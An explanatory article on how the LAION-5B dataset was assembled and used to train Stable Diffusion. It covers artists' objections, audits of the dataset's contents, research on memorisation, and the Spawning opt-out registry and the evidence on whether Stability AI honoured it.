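# Stable Diffusion's Training Data: LAION-5B, Artists' Consent and the Spawning Opt-Out

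## How LAION-5B was built and used to train Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is an AI model that generates images from written descriptions. A university group in Munich, the company Runway and the English start-up Stability AI developed it together, and anyone has been able to download it since 22 August 2022. They trained it on images that other people had put on the web, which they found through LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. The German non-profit LAION had published the list in March 2022. Artists and photo agencies objected that nobody had asked their permission. In December 2022, Stability AI said it would exclude works that artists had flagged through the website Have I Been Trained when it trained Stable Diffusion 3.

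Much of what is publicly known about who did what on Stable Diffusion comes from a 2025 English High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, in a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability. The model's design came from CompVis, a computer vision group under Professor Björn Ommer that had moved from Heidelberg to Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of Runway worked on the December 2021 paper that set out the method, latent diffusion, and they led the first release. Stability, under its founder Emad Mostaque, let Rombach and a colleague use its computing cluster at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

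Stability admitted in court that it also gave LAION access to the AWS cluster around the time LAION-5B came out, and Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, name Stability and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as sponsors of the work. Two of the paper's co-authors also worked at Stability. Richard Vencu, who set up the dataset's AWS infrastructure, had a job there from February 2022, and Katherine Crowson was its lead generative AI developer by August. Although CompVis published versions 1.1 to 1.4 on its own web pages, and the judge held that Stability bore no direct liability for that release, Stability had supplied computing both to LAION and for training the model. Rombach joined the company that autumn, and on 24 November 2022 Stability released version 2.0 under its own name.

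### From web pages to image–text pairs

LAION built its datasets because the largest collections of captioned images belonged to companies that kept them private. OpenAI, for instance, had trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, on 400 million image-text pairs that it never released. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) announced LAION's first substitute, LAION-400M, in August 2021. CompVis trained the forerunner of Stable Diffusion on that dataset. LAION used much the same procedure to build LAION-5B, which has about fourteen times as many pairs.

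The raw material came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. A recent snapshot covers around 3 billion pages. LAION searched Common Crawl's metadata files, which list the links and image tags on each page, for image tags with alt text, and used that text as the captions in LAION-5B. Alt text is text in a page's code that replaces an image when it cannot appear, and screen readers read it aloud to blind users. A language detector then sorted the captions into English, other languages, and those with no clear language, which were mostly names of products and places.

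About 300 small rented machines then downloaded the images behind the links, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. LAION removed every image-text pair with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with files that looked malicious, too large or redundant. In LAION-400M, at least, Schuhmann explains that two entries counted as duplicates only if both the web address and the text were the same, so a picture that five websites had copied could appear five times.

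The CLIP filter made the deepest cut. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, u, and a text into another list of the same length, v. The CLIP similarity of the pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the result, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. It scored all other pairs with a multilingual version of CLIP and removed those below 0.26. These cut-offs have some basis in human judgement, though they look low on a scale that ends at 1. For LAION-400M, the group had tried different values and had people judge how well the texts fitted the images. It settled on 0.3, but noted that 0.28 or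 0.29 also seemed acceptable in many cases.

Schuhmann and colleagues report that LAION filtered about 50 billion candidate images down to 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English captions (LAION-2B-en), 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion have no clear language. LAION also used CLIP to remove images it judged illegal, but it tagged other sexual or offensive material and left it in. Later audits of the dataset's contents cast doubt on that choice.

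The score measures whether the text and picture match, and carries no information about who made the picture or on what terms. LAION-400M's files had a column for a Creative Commons licence, with a question mark wherever LAION had found none, but LAION did not use the column in filtering. If anything, the procedure favoured professional work with good descriptions. Getty Images, for example, puts a caption in the alt text of every picture on its sites, which is the kind of text the pipeline searched for.

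LAION did not notify the people whose material it collected. In the dataset's documentation, Schuhmann and colleagues argue that the crawl obeyed each site's robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator can tell crawlers to keep out, and that users had therefore consented. This argument is weak for artists because it leaves the decision to whoever runs the website, often a shop, a gallery or a social network. An operator who allowed search engines to crawl a site in 2015 had not agreed to the use of its images for training image generators.

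### From links to copies

LAION-5B contains no image files. Each entry lists an identifier, the image's web address, the caption, the height and width, the CLIP similarity, and two scores between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to be pornographic and to carry a watermark. LAION released this metadata under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and it claims no rights in the pictures. It had released LAION-400M in the same way. LAION kept a 10-terabyte version of that dataset with the images included for internal use only, and Schuhmann said others had to download the pictures themselves "due to licensing issues".

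Anyone training a model on the list must therefore first download the images behind the links, a step called materialisation. LAION wrote a free tool for this, img2dataset, which can download all of LAION-5B in about a week using ten machines. Both sides in the Getty case agreed that training Stable Diffusion required this step. According to Stability's account, which the High Court of Justice sets out, the images were copied twice. The trainers first downloaded every image in the relevant subset to Amazon's S3 storage service. During training, the machines retrieved the stored images and copied them temporarily into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs).

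LAION explains in its documentation that if people have an image deleted from the website that hosts it, the image disappears from LAION-5B automatically, because the dataset contains only links. Deleting the image doesn't remove copies that developers have already stored, and it doesn't change models that have already finished training on it.

Thomas Brox, the computer scientist who gave expert evidence for Stability, put LAION-5B at around 220 terabytes once downloaded and the weights of Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.4, the numbers that make up the trained model, at 3.44 gigabytes. The dataset is about 64,000 times larger, so the weights cannot hold all the pictures, but the difference in size does not rule out near-exact reproduction of a few. In CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published with the model, Rombach and Esser report that they took no extra steps to remove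 duplicates and saw some memorisation of images that occurred more than once.

### Which images trained which version

In training, an encoder first compresses each image, turning a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. The program then adds random noise to the grid, and the network uses the noisy grid and the caption to predict that noise. The difference between its prediction and the noise that was added determines a small change to the network's weights, and each training step combines these changes over a batch of images (2,048 for Stable Diffusion). To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text.

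The trainers used LAION subsets for every version of Stable Diffusion, rather than the whole of LAION-5B. They or LAION had selected these subsets by language, image size and predicted quality. The CompVis model card gives the details for versions 1.1 to 1.4, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives them for version 2.0. The details for version 2.1 come from a copy of the card on Hugging Face and from Stability AI's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, an entry in Microsoft's model catalogue.

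| Version | Continues from | Training images | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | new model | LAION-2B-en, then laion-high-resolution (170 million images of at least 1024×1024 pixels) | 237,000 at 256×256, then 194,000 at 512×512 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | laion-improved-aesthetics: English, at least 512×512, aesthetic score above 5.0, watermark probability below 0.5 | 515,000 at 512×512 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | same as 1.2, with 10% of captions left out | 195,000 at 512×512 |
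| 1.4 | 1.2 | laion-aesthetics v2 5+, with 10% of captions left out | 225,000 at 512×512 |
| 2.0 (base) | new model | subset of LAION-5B with pornography threshold 0.1 and aesthetic score of at least 4.5 | 550,000 at 256×256, then 850,000 at 512×512 |
| 2.0 (768) | 2.0 (base) | same subset, then its images of 768×768 | 150,000, then 140,000 |
| 2.1 (base) | 2.0 (base) | same subset with pornography threshold 0.98 | 220,000 |
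| 2.1 (768) | 2.0 (768) | same subset with threshold 0.1, then 0.98 | 55,000, then 155,000 |

Schuhmann and colleagues describe the end of version 1's training slightly differently, with 390,000 steps on laion-improved-aesthetics. The accounts differ on how long the last stage ran and which aesthetic selection it used, but every image still came from LAION-5B.

The aesthetic score is a small model's prediction, based on CLIP embeddings, of how attractive a picture is. A cut-off on that score probably favours the finished work of illustrators and photographers over snapshots and product shots. Filtering by watermark score has the opposite effect, since agencies stamp watermarks on their previews, but a threshold of 0.5 removes only pictures that the detector rates as more likely than not to have one.

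The table implies that an image could be in LAION-2B-en without being used in training. If the batch size of 2,048 held throughout, the first 237,000 steps used about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of the English pairs. The next 194,000 steps used about 397 million, enough to go through the 170 million high-resolution images more than twice. Large images were therefore far more likely than small ones to influence the model.

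Later filters did not undo earlier training. Version 1.4 was trained starting from the weights of 1.2, which was trained starting from those of 1.1, and the High Court of Justice found no evidence that anyone had filtered out watermarked images for 1.1. An image that failed the watermark test for version 1.2 could therefore already have slightly affected the weights that 1.2 started from.

Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch with a new text encoder and a new subset of the data, selected by its DeepFloyd team. The pornography filter relied on a classifier's estimate of how likely each image was to be explicit. Stability AI set a strict threshold of 0.1 for version 2.0, then raised it to 0.98 for version 2.1, which let in nearly everything except images the classifier was almost sure were explicit. The version 2.0 model card does not list a watermark filter, but a member of the DeepFloyd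 team testified in the Getty case that the team had used one. The model cards for the next generation, Stable Diffusion XL, no longer identify the training data.

### One picture through the filters

Suppose an illustrator posts a watercolour on her portfolio site. The file is 1,600 by 1,200 pixels and 400 kilobytes, and its alt text is "watercolour of a red lighthouse in a storm".

Common Crawl copies the page, and LAION's software finds an image tag with alt text. A language detector classifies the text as English. A worker machine downloads the image, and the text and file exceed the minimums of 5 characters and 5 kilobytes. CLIP gives the pair a similarity score of 0.33, above the 0.28 threshold, so LAION adds the link and caption to LAION-2B-en, the English subset of LAION-5B. LAION's detectors also assign the image a watermark probability of 0.08 and a pornography score of 0.01.

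Months later, the trainers download the images in the subsets. The illustrator's site is still up, so they are able to store a copy of her watercolour at Amazon. It has about a one in five chance of being used in the first stage of training version 1.1. It also qualifies for the second stage because both its sides exceed 1,024 pixels, and the network probably trains on it two or three times. Its aesthetic score of 6.1 and low watermark probability qualify it for laion-improved-aesthetics, the subset used for version 1.2. It is also included in laion-aesthetics v2 5+, the subset used for version 1.4. No one has asked the illustrator for permission. A robots.txt file on her site could have kept the crawler out, but the later filters checked only her caption, the file size and the picture's appearance.

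The picture would have failed the length check if its alt text had been "img1". With "DSC_04127", it would have passed that check but very likely failed the similarity check. If she had written her name across the middle in large translucent letters, the watermark probability might have been 0.7, and the picture would have been used to train version 1.1 but excluded from version 1.2 onwards. These outcomes depended on incidental choices in web design, and an artist who described her work carefully for blind visitors and showed it at full size, without a watermark, was the most likely to have it used in training.

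### Research advice and commercial use

LAION advised against using its datasets in products. Schuhmann warned in 2021 that LAION-400M was for research and "not meant for any real-world production or application". Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using LAION-5B in its current form only for academic research, and in their documentation they also ruled out putting any model based on it into production. This advice covered every product, though the main concern was bias and harmful content rather than copyright or artists' wishes.

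Stable Diffusion went beyond those limits. CompVis said the model was intended only for research but released it under a licence that permits commercial use. On the day of the public release, Stability also pointed users to DreamStudio, its paid service, which ran version 1.4. LAION was also involved. In chat messages from 8 August 2022 that the High Court of Justice quotes, Schuhmann asked whether the launch would be a joint effort of Stability, LAION, CompVis and the research group EleutherAI, and suggested a video to answer "the controversial questions" in advance. By mid-October, according to Mostaque, DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had made over 170 million images.

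## What the dataset contained and why artists objected

LAION had published its list, so outsiders could check what was on it. Within days of Stable Diffusion's release, the American writer Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison began to do so. Baio reported the results in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* on his blog, Waxy, in late August 2022. In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, Willison (2022) explained how they had built their search tool.

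### Whose pictures were in the data

Baio and Willison wanted to show all of the roughly 600 million images that Baio counted in the later stages of training version 1, but hosting that many records would have cost too much. They instead used an existing subset of 12,096,835 images with English captions and a predicted aesthetic score of 6 or more. By Baio's count, that was about 2% of the 600 million and 0.5% of the English image-caption pairs. The trainers had used a cut-off of about 5, so this higher-scoring subset wasn't a random sample of the training images. Willison loaded the web addresses, captions and scores into a public database and counted the images from each domain.

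Just 100 domains supplied about 47% of the images. The table shows some of them, with a few smaller hosts that matter to artists.

| Host | What people use it for | Images | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | collecting pictures from around the web | over 1 million | 8.5% |
| WordPress | blogs | 819,000 | 6.8% |
| Fine Art America | selling prints | 698,000 | 5.8% |
| 123RF | stock photographs | 497,000 | 4.1% |
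| SmugMug | photographers' portfolios | 232,000 | 1.9% |
| DeviantArt | sharing art | 67,000 | 0.6% |
| Getty Images | stock and news photographs | 15,000 | 0.1% |
| ArtStation | game and film artists' portfolios | 6,292 | 0.05% |

An image's host is only the site where LAION found the file. Baio found another 2,740 images with "artstation" in the caption that came from other sites, such as Pinterest. An illustrator's work could therefore end up in the data because a fan had pinned it, even if she kept crawlers off her own website.

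Baio also searched the captions for the names of more than 1,800 artists, taken from an online guide to names that people put in prompts. Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages who died in 2012, came first with 9,268 images. Only three of the top 25 were still alive: Phil Koch, Erin Hanson and Steve Henderson. Some of the living artists whom users imitated most were rare in the captions. Only 73 captions named James Gurney, and 15 named Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter. These counts are minimums, because a caption search misses every picture whose caption leaves out the artist. If the rate held across the 600 million, about 750 captions would have named Rutkowski.

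### What the aesthetics predictor favoured

The score that defined this sample had also helped select the training data, so it matters whose taste the score reflects. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explained that the predictor uses CLIP's list of numbers for a picture to estimate how people would rate it from 1 to 10 if asked how much they liked it.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings used to train the predictor. About 60% of its 428,632 training images were photographs from an English-language contest site, rated by the site's members. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the remaining 6% came from LAION-5B itself and were rated by 18 volunteers. Schuhmann gave the three collections equal weight because that best suited his "subjective taste". Unlike the other raters, the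 contest site's members judged how well a photograph met a theme, but the predictor was trained on their votes as if they rated the picture alone.

To find out what it rewards, Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia that mostly covers Western painting. They also compared the captions and domains of LAION images on either side of a score of 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" pictures. Some of the WikiArt results:

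| Group | Median score | Images at 6.5 or more | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 539 | 4,602 |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 693 | 14,112 |
| Illustrations | 5.36 | 11 | 1,902 |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 | 4,968 |
| Edouard Cortès, painter of Paris streets | 7.09 | 208 | 214 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 | 762 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0 | 479 |

Only 177 of the museum's works scored at least 6.5, and 132 of those were oil paintings or Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 177 came from its Egyptian, Islamic, or Greek and Roman departments. Among the LAION images that scored at least 6.5, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often.

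However, the audit overstates what Stable Diffusion's trainers excluded, because they used cut-offs lower than 6.5 and applied no aesthetic filter to version 1.1. At 5.0, the threshold for version 1.2, more than half of the Picassos and Dalís would have passed, but more than half of the abstract paintings would have failed, as would more than half of the works in 15 of the museum's 19 departments.

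Being selected was the bigger grievance for working artists. The 25 largest domains supplied about 36% of LAION images that scored at least 4.5, but about 52% of those that scored at least 6.5. Most of the domains that joined the top 25 at the higher threshold were sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, including DeviantArt, Redbubble and Flickr. Baio and Willison's sample, which had a cut-off of 6, therefore probably contains a larger share of such work than the training data did. Each rise in the threshold also seems to have shifted training towards the work of people who later complained.

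### Private and illegal images

In September 2022, a Californian artist who uses the name Lapine discovered that LAION-5B included private medical photographs her doctor had taken in 2013, as Ars Technica reported in *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022). Ars Technica also found thousands of similar patient photographs, according to the AI Incident Database's *Lapine* entry. In PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022), Lapine compared the use of the photographs to "receiving stolen property".

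In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse images, then used classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which outside bodies had validated. LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before Thiel's report came out.

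Stability responded that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and removed unsafe content before training, O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. Those measures didn't address version 1.5, the older release still in wide use, which Stability said it had not published.

On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned list of about 5.5 billion pairs. It removed 2,236 links that matched records of known abuse images from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel. LAION calls this figure an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but matching can't find images that nobody has reported. Human Rights Watch had also sent LAION links to photographs of children, and LAION removed those too. Fortune (2024) reported that Human Rights Watch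 had found at least 170 links to photographs and personal details of Brazilian children and thought the true number was much higher. The new list did not change models already trained on the old one.

LAION's general defence is that open data lets anyone inspect a dataset and help improve it. The record partly supports this. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run Baio's search on the private data behind its image generator DALL-E 2. But outsiders made most of these discoveries after Stable Diffusion had trained on the data. Inspection before release was possible. O'Brien and Hadero note that Google built its own generator, Imagen, on a LAION dataset and decided in 2022 not to release Imagen to the public after an audit found pornography and racist slurs. Access has since narrowed. Willison's search tool was offline by 20 December 2023, and researchers who want Re-LAION-5B must state their affiliation.

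### How often the model reproduces a training image

An image model won't necessarily reproduce a picture it was trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced a particular training image almost exactly, which is known as memorisation. The team, which included Nicholas Carlini of Google, expected this mostly with pictures that appeared many times in the data. They used CLIP to find near-duplicates among 160 million training images and selected the 350,000 most duplicated. They then generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all.

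The model starts from fresh random noise every time, so 500 pictures from one prompt should normally differ. If at least 10 of them were nearly identical, the researchers treated this as a sign of memorisation. They then compared the result with the training image by measuring the distance between the two:

distance(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding pixel values in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Identical images have a distance of 0. The team counted an image as extracted if the distance was 0.15 or less. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

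Ninety-four images met this test, and the researchers found more by eye, bringing the total to 109. That is about one for every 3,200 captions, even though they had picked the captions most likely to make the model reproduce a training image. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and others showed products, logos or posters. Only about a tenth were other art or graphics. Around 35% carried an explicit copyright notice restricting their use.

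Duplicates matter because each appearance of an image in training changes the network's weights slightly. A hundred appearances push the weights in much the same direction, while the effect of a single appearance is mixed with those of millions of other pictures. Extraction worked most often for images with at least 100 near-copies in the data, but the researchers had specifically searched for duplicates, so the real threshold could be lower. They also tried 10,000 images that were very unlike the rest, which models tend to memorise more easily, and extracted none from Stable Diffusion. Imagen memorised more, reproducing 23 of 1,000 heavily duplicated images and 3 of 500 unusual ones.

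Removing duplicates from the training data reduces how many training images a model reproduces, but doesn't eliminate the problem. In a separate test with small models and a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained. The number of training images that the model reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986. LAION's procedure was much weaker, since it treated the same picture at two web addresses as two entries.

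Version 1.4 was therefore unlikely to produce an exact copy of a watercolour that had appeared once, on the illustrator's own site. The risk was greater for a famous poster that thousands of sites had reposted. The 109 images are a minimum, because the team tried only a small share of the captions and used a strict definition of a copy. A new but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, for example, didn't count.

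### Imitating a style

A new picture in Rutkowski's style would not have counted either, and this was what he objected to. Rutkowski paints dragons, castles and storms in a classical style for games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. In September 2022, MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* reported that his name was a more popular prompt than Picasso's. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* cited figures from the search site Lexica showing that about 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts had used his name.

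The two kinds of output come from the same training. If captions with an artist's name often accompany a certain light, palette and brushwork, the network learns to produce those features when the name is in a prompt, without needing to reproduce any one painting. A few hundred captions may have been enough for the model to learn Rutkowski's style, or its text encoder may have contributed. Version 1 interpreted prompts with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on a private collection of captions.

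Rutkowski worried that AI art would flood the internet and bury his own. "I probably won't be able to find my work out there," he said, as *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*, by Dupré, reports. Hyperallergic found that this was already happening, with images falsely credited to him crowding his paintings out of search results. He and other artists asked Stability to remove their work from its models.

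Baio had set out the wider case in an August 2022 essay, *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*. He asked whether it was ethical to train on copyrighted work without permission or attribution, to let people generate new work in artists' styles without paying the artists, and to charge for the service. His example was NightCafe, a site that offered paying customers a list of artists to imitate, including Rutkowski and other living artists. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on Marvel films, made the same demands for consent, credit and compensation before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

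Defenders of the technology often reply that a model learns patterns from pictures, much as a student does in a museum. Baio called the comparison "completely absurd", because no student absorbs hundreds of millions of images and then produces thousands of new ones every minute. "Learning patterns" is a mostly accurate description of the mechanism, and the low extraction rate supports it. But it only addresses the charge of copying, and Rutkowski objected that the patterns came from his work and that the results competed with it under his name.

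A related defence is that one image among 160 million has almost no influence on the model. This is probably true of most single images, but the defence is less convincing for an artist whose name works as a prompt, because the name draws on everything the model associates with that person. The argument would also apply to every contributor, so nobody's permission would matter, even though the model couldn't exist without all of them together.

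In the interview Baio quoted, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said, "I think the benefits far outweigh any negativity," and added that people needed to get used to such models because they were coming anyway. He didn't address consent. An illustrator losing commissions could accept that the total benefit is large and still ask why she should bear the cost.

### The "data laundering" charge

In the autumn of 2022 Baio described the way the project was organised as data laundering, in which a company pays a non-profit or a university to collect the data and train the model, then uses the result commercially. In a passage that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) featured, he argued that this arrangement lets corporations "avoid accountability and potential legal liability", since infringement is harder to argue when the collecting and training took place in a non-commercial setting.

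The facts fit much of this description. Stability supplied computing power to both LAION and CompVis and sold access to the finished model from the day of release. Mostaque said that money from his hedge fund career had largely funded both Stability and LAION.

The facts don't establish the motive that "laundering" implies. Schuhmann told O'Brien and Hadero that LAION's purpose was to keep a handful of powerful companies from controlling AI. LAION gave the list to everyone, including Stability's competitors, and its researchers used it to build open versions of CLIP that others could check and reproduce. But a non-profit can sincerely want open research and still, in practice, spare a company from having to ask for permission.

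Baio doubted that a system that had to ask artists for permission first could have existed. In his August essay, he wrote that companies should "at the very least" let people keep their work out of future training data.

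## How the Have I Been Trained opt-out worked and whether Stability honoured it

Stability made such an offer four months later. The offer depended on Spawning, an organisation that Mat Dryhurst and the musician Holly Herndon had founded in September 2022 to build tools for artists who wanted a say over training data. Spawning ran the search site Have I Been Trained and kept the Do Not Train Registry, a list of works whose owners had refused AI training.

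### From a search to a registered refusal

Visitors to Have I Been Trained typed keywords or uploaded a picture, and the site searched LAION-5B for matches, according to DesignTAXI's *New Website Tells You If Your Images Have Been Fed To Art-Generating*. Artists who found their own work could flag it. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes selecting several results and adding them to the registry together. The process seems to have been slower at first, since The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* reported in March 2023 that tools for removing many of one artist's images at once had not been ready in time for Stable Diffusion 3.

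Owners could also register a whole web domain or flag images through a browser extension. Platforms such as ArtStation and Shutterstock sent opt-out requests in bulk, either because their artists had asked them to or because the platforms excluded images by default.

None of this affected a model until a developer consulted the list. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* describes the intended process. A developer starts with a list of links, such as a LAION subset. The developer's software sends the links to Spawning, in batches of up to 10,000 in Spawning's published code, removes any that are in the registry, and then downloads the rest.

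Spawning had good reason to check this late. A crawler reads a site's robots.txt file when it copies the page, but a developer may download the images years later, directly from the server that stores them, without rechecking the file. An owner who changes their mind in between can still opt out through the registry.

Each entry in the registry refers to one file at one address. Spawning conceded that there was "currently no effective way to register a universal opt-out" covering every copy of a picture. If a fan has pinned the illustrator's red lighthouse painting on Pinterest and a print shop has uploaded it too, she must find and register both of those copies as well as the one on her own site. Registering her domain doesn't cover the other two, because they are on other sites.

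As a rough guide, about 30% of the images in Baio and Willison's sample that came from ArtStation or named it in the caption were on other sites' servers. Those images would have stayed in the training data even if ArtStation had registered all its own addresses.

Open Future's *Considerations of opt-out compliance policies* (2024) contrasts identifiers based on location, such as a web address or domain, with identifiers for the work itself. Work-based identifiers would suit artists better, and a large developer could use them. Developers who remove duplicates from training data already have to identify files that show the same picture, so they could remove every copy of a registered work at the same time.

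According to The Decoder, Spawning said it had reviewed each copyright claim by hand. That is plausible for tens of thousands of individual requests, but nobody could have inspected tens of millions of pictures that way, so Spawning presumably trusted the platforms. A false claim would have done little harm, since it could only keep a picture out of training.

### What Stability promised

When Spawning announced the arrangement in December 2022, Mostaque presented it as voluntary. VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* quotes his tweet: "There is no legal reason for this we believe." He was curious how models trained on different datasets would compare and expected most people to opt in eventually. He also admitted that the job was difficult at this scale, and asked what should happen if an artist's image was on a news site.

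Dryhurst said artists had "around a couple of weeks" to opt out, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022), but the deadline eventually fell on 3 March 2023.

Stability's promise was originally for Stable Diffusion 3, but the company soon described it more broadly. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a statement to Congress in May 2023, Stability AI said it would honour the requests in "upcoming releases of Stable Diffusion". In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Brooks (2023), its head of public policy, told a Senate subcommittee on 12 July that Stability would honour "over 160 million opt-out requests in upcoming training" for new models.

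Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) came out later that month. Read literally, the May statement covered it. The July statement probably didn't, because a model so close to release must have finished most of its training. SDXL's model cards don't name its training data, so the best clue is Spawning's early 2024 list of Stability models whose training data had registered works removed. The list doesn't include SDXL, though Spawning would have had good reason to mention it if it qualified. Stability therefore probably did not apply the opt-out requests to SDXL, although this conclusion rests on the model's absence from the list.

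### Eighty million works

In March 2023, Spawning announced that it had collected opt-out requests for about 80 million works. According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), just over 40,000 came through Have I Been Trained, and more than 79 million came from platforms and large rights holders. The table compares the totals with the size of LAION-5B.

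| Requests | Number | Share of 5.85 billion links | Share of 2.32 billion English links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, March 2023 | 40,000 | 0.0007% | 0.002% |
| All, March 2023 | 80 million | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| All, July 2023 | 160 million | 2.7% | 6.9% |

The figures in the last column are maximums, because the calculation assumes every registered image had an English caption. The July row also assumes every address was in LAION-5B, which Brooks did not say.

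Individuals made about one in 2,000 of the opt-out requests. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many artists refused, because a stock agency can register millions of photographs without consulting the people who took them.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, thought the trouble lay in who had to do the work. In AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough*, they estimated what it would cost artists to opt out 100 million images, or about 5% of the training data, one at a time. They allowed a minute for each image, to upload it, look through the results and select the matches, and valued an artist's time at $15 an hour:

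100,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 × $15 = $25 million

That is about 1.7 million hours, or 800 years of full-time work. It came to around a quarter of the money Stability had raised by then.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each image takes a minute. At ten seconds an image, which seems possible when a search returns a whole page of one artist's work, the cost falls to about $4 million. Bulk requests cost far less still. The time artists actually spent was worth far less than $25 million. At a minute each, the 40,000 individual requests took about 670 hours, worth $10,000. Most artists did not opt out, many because they had never heard that they could.

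### The evidence on Stable Diffusion 3

Stability announced Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024. Within days, Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* stated that Stability had "removed images that were opted out" from the training datasets for this model and Stable Cascade, another Stability image generator from the same month. Spawning called the removal a huge win for rights holders.

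Spawning's post is the best evidence that Stability kept its promise. It deserves some weight because Spawning supplied the list and would have known whether Stability had asked for it. However, Spawning did not say how many images were removed, and it used the same post to promote its tools to other developers. Supplying the list also does not show how thoroughly Stability applied it.

Stability's technical documents don't corroborate the statement. Its research paper on Stable Diffusion 3 lists three filters for the training data, which removed sexual content, images with low predicted aesthetic scores, and duplicates. It doesn't list an opt-out filter. The model card for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which Stability released for download in June 2024, gives the training set's size, one billion images, but not its sources.

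Stable Diffusion 3.5 followed in October 2024, too late for Spawning's statement to cover it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* (2024) describes the training data in one sentence, as a wide variety "including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". "Filtered" could mean that opted-out works were removed, or only that pornography was. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* entry, which rates the model's openness, describes the language on data as unclear and reports that no training code was found.

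Stability AI's integrity report for April 2024 to April 2025 describes data from the public internet, partners and the company's own synthetic generation, and explains how Stability screens for child abuse material. It doesn't mention Spawning or artists' opt-outs. It lists "publicly available websites" as a source alongside open datasets. Have I Been Trained let artists search LAION-5B, so they could not have used it to find pictures that Stability had collected elsewhere.

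A Californian law might have forced Stability to disclose more about its training data. AB 2013, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024) act, requires developers of generative systems released since the start of 2022 to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have complied, and that the act sets no specific penalty for developers who don't. Searches up to December 2026 found no such summary from Stability, although one may exist.

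Even a published statement might not help much. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) points out that neither the act nor any official guidance defines how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), from the rival image-model company Black Forest Labs, describes "a proprietary mix of textual and image data". An artist could not tell from this description whether her paintings were included.

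The EU has also required training-data summaries. As of December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* list included 80 published summaries and 46 models for which the lab considered a summary mandatory but could not find one. No Stability model was in either group.

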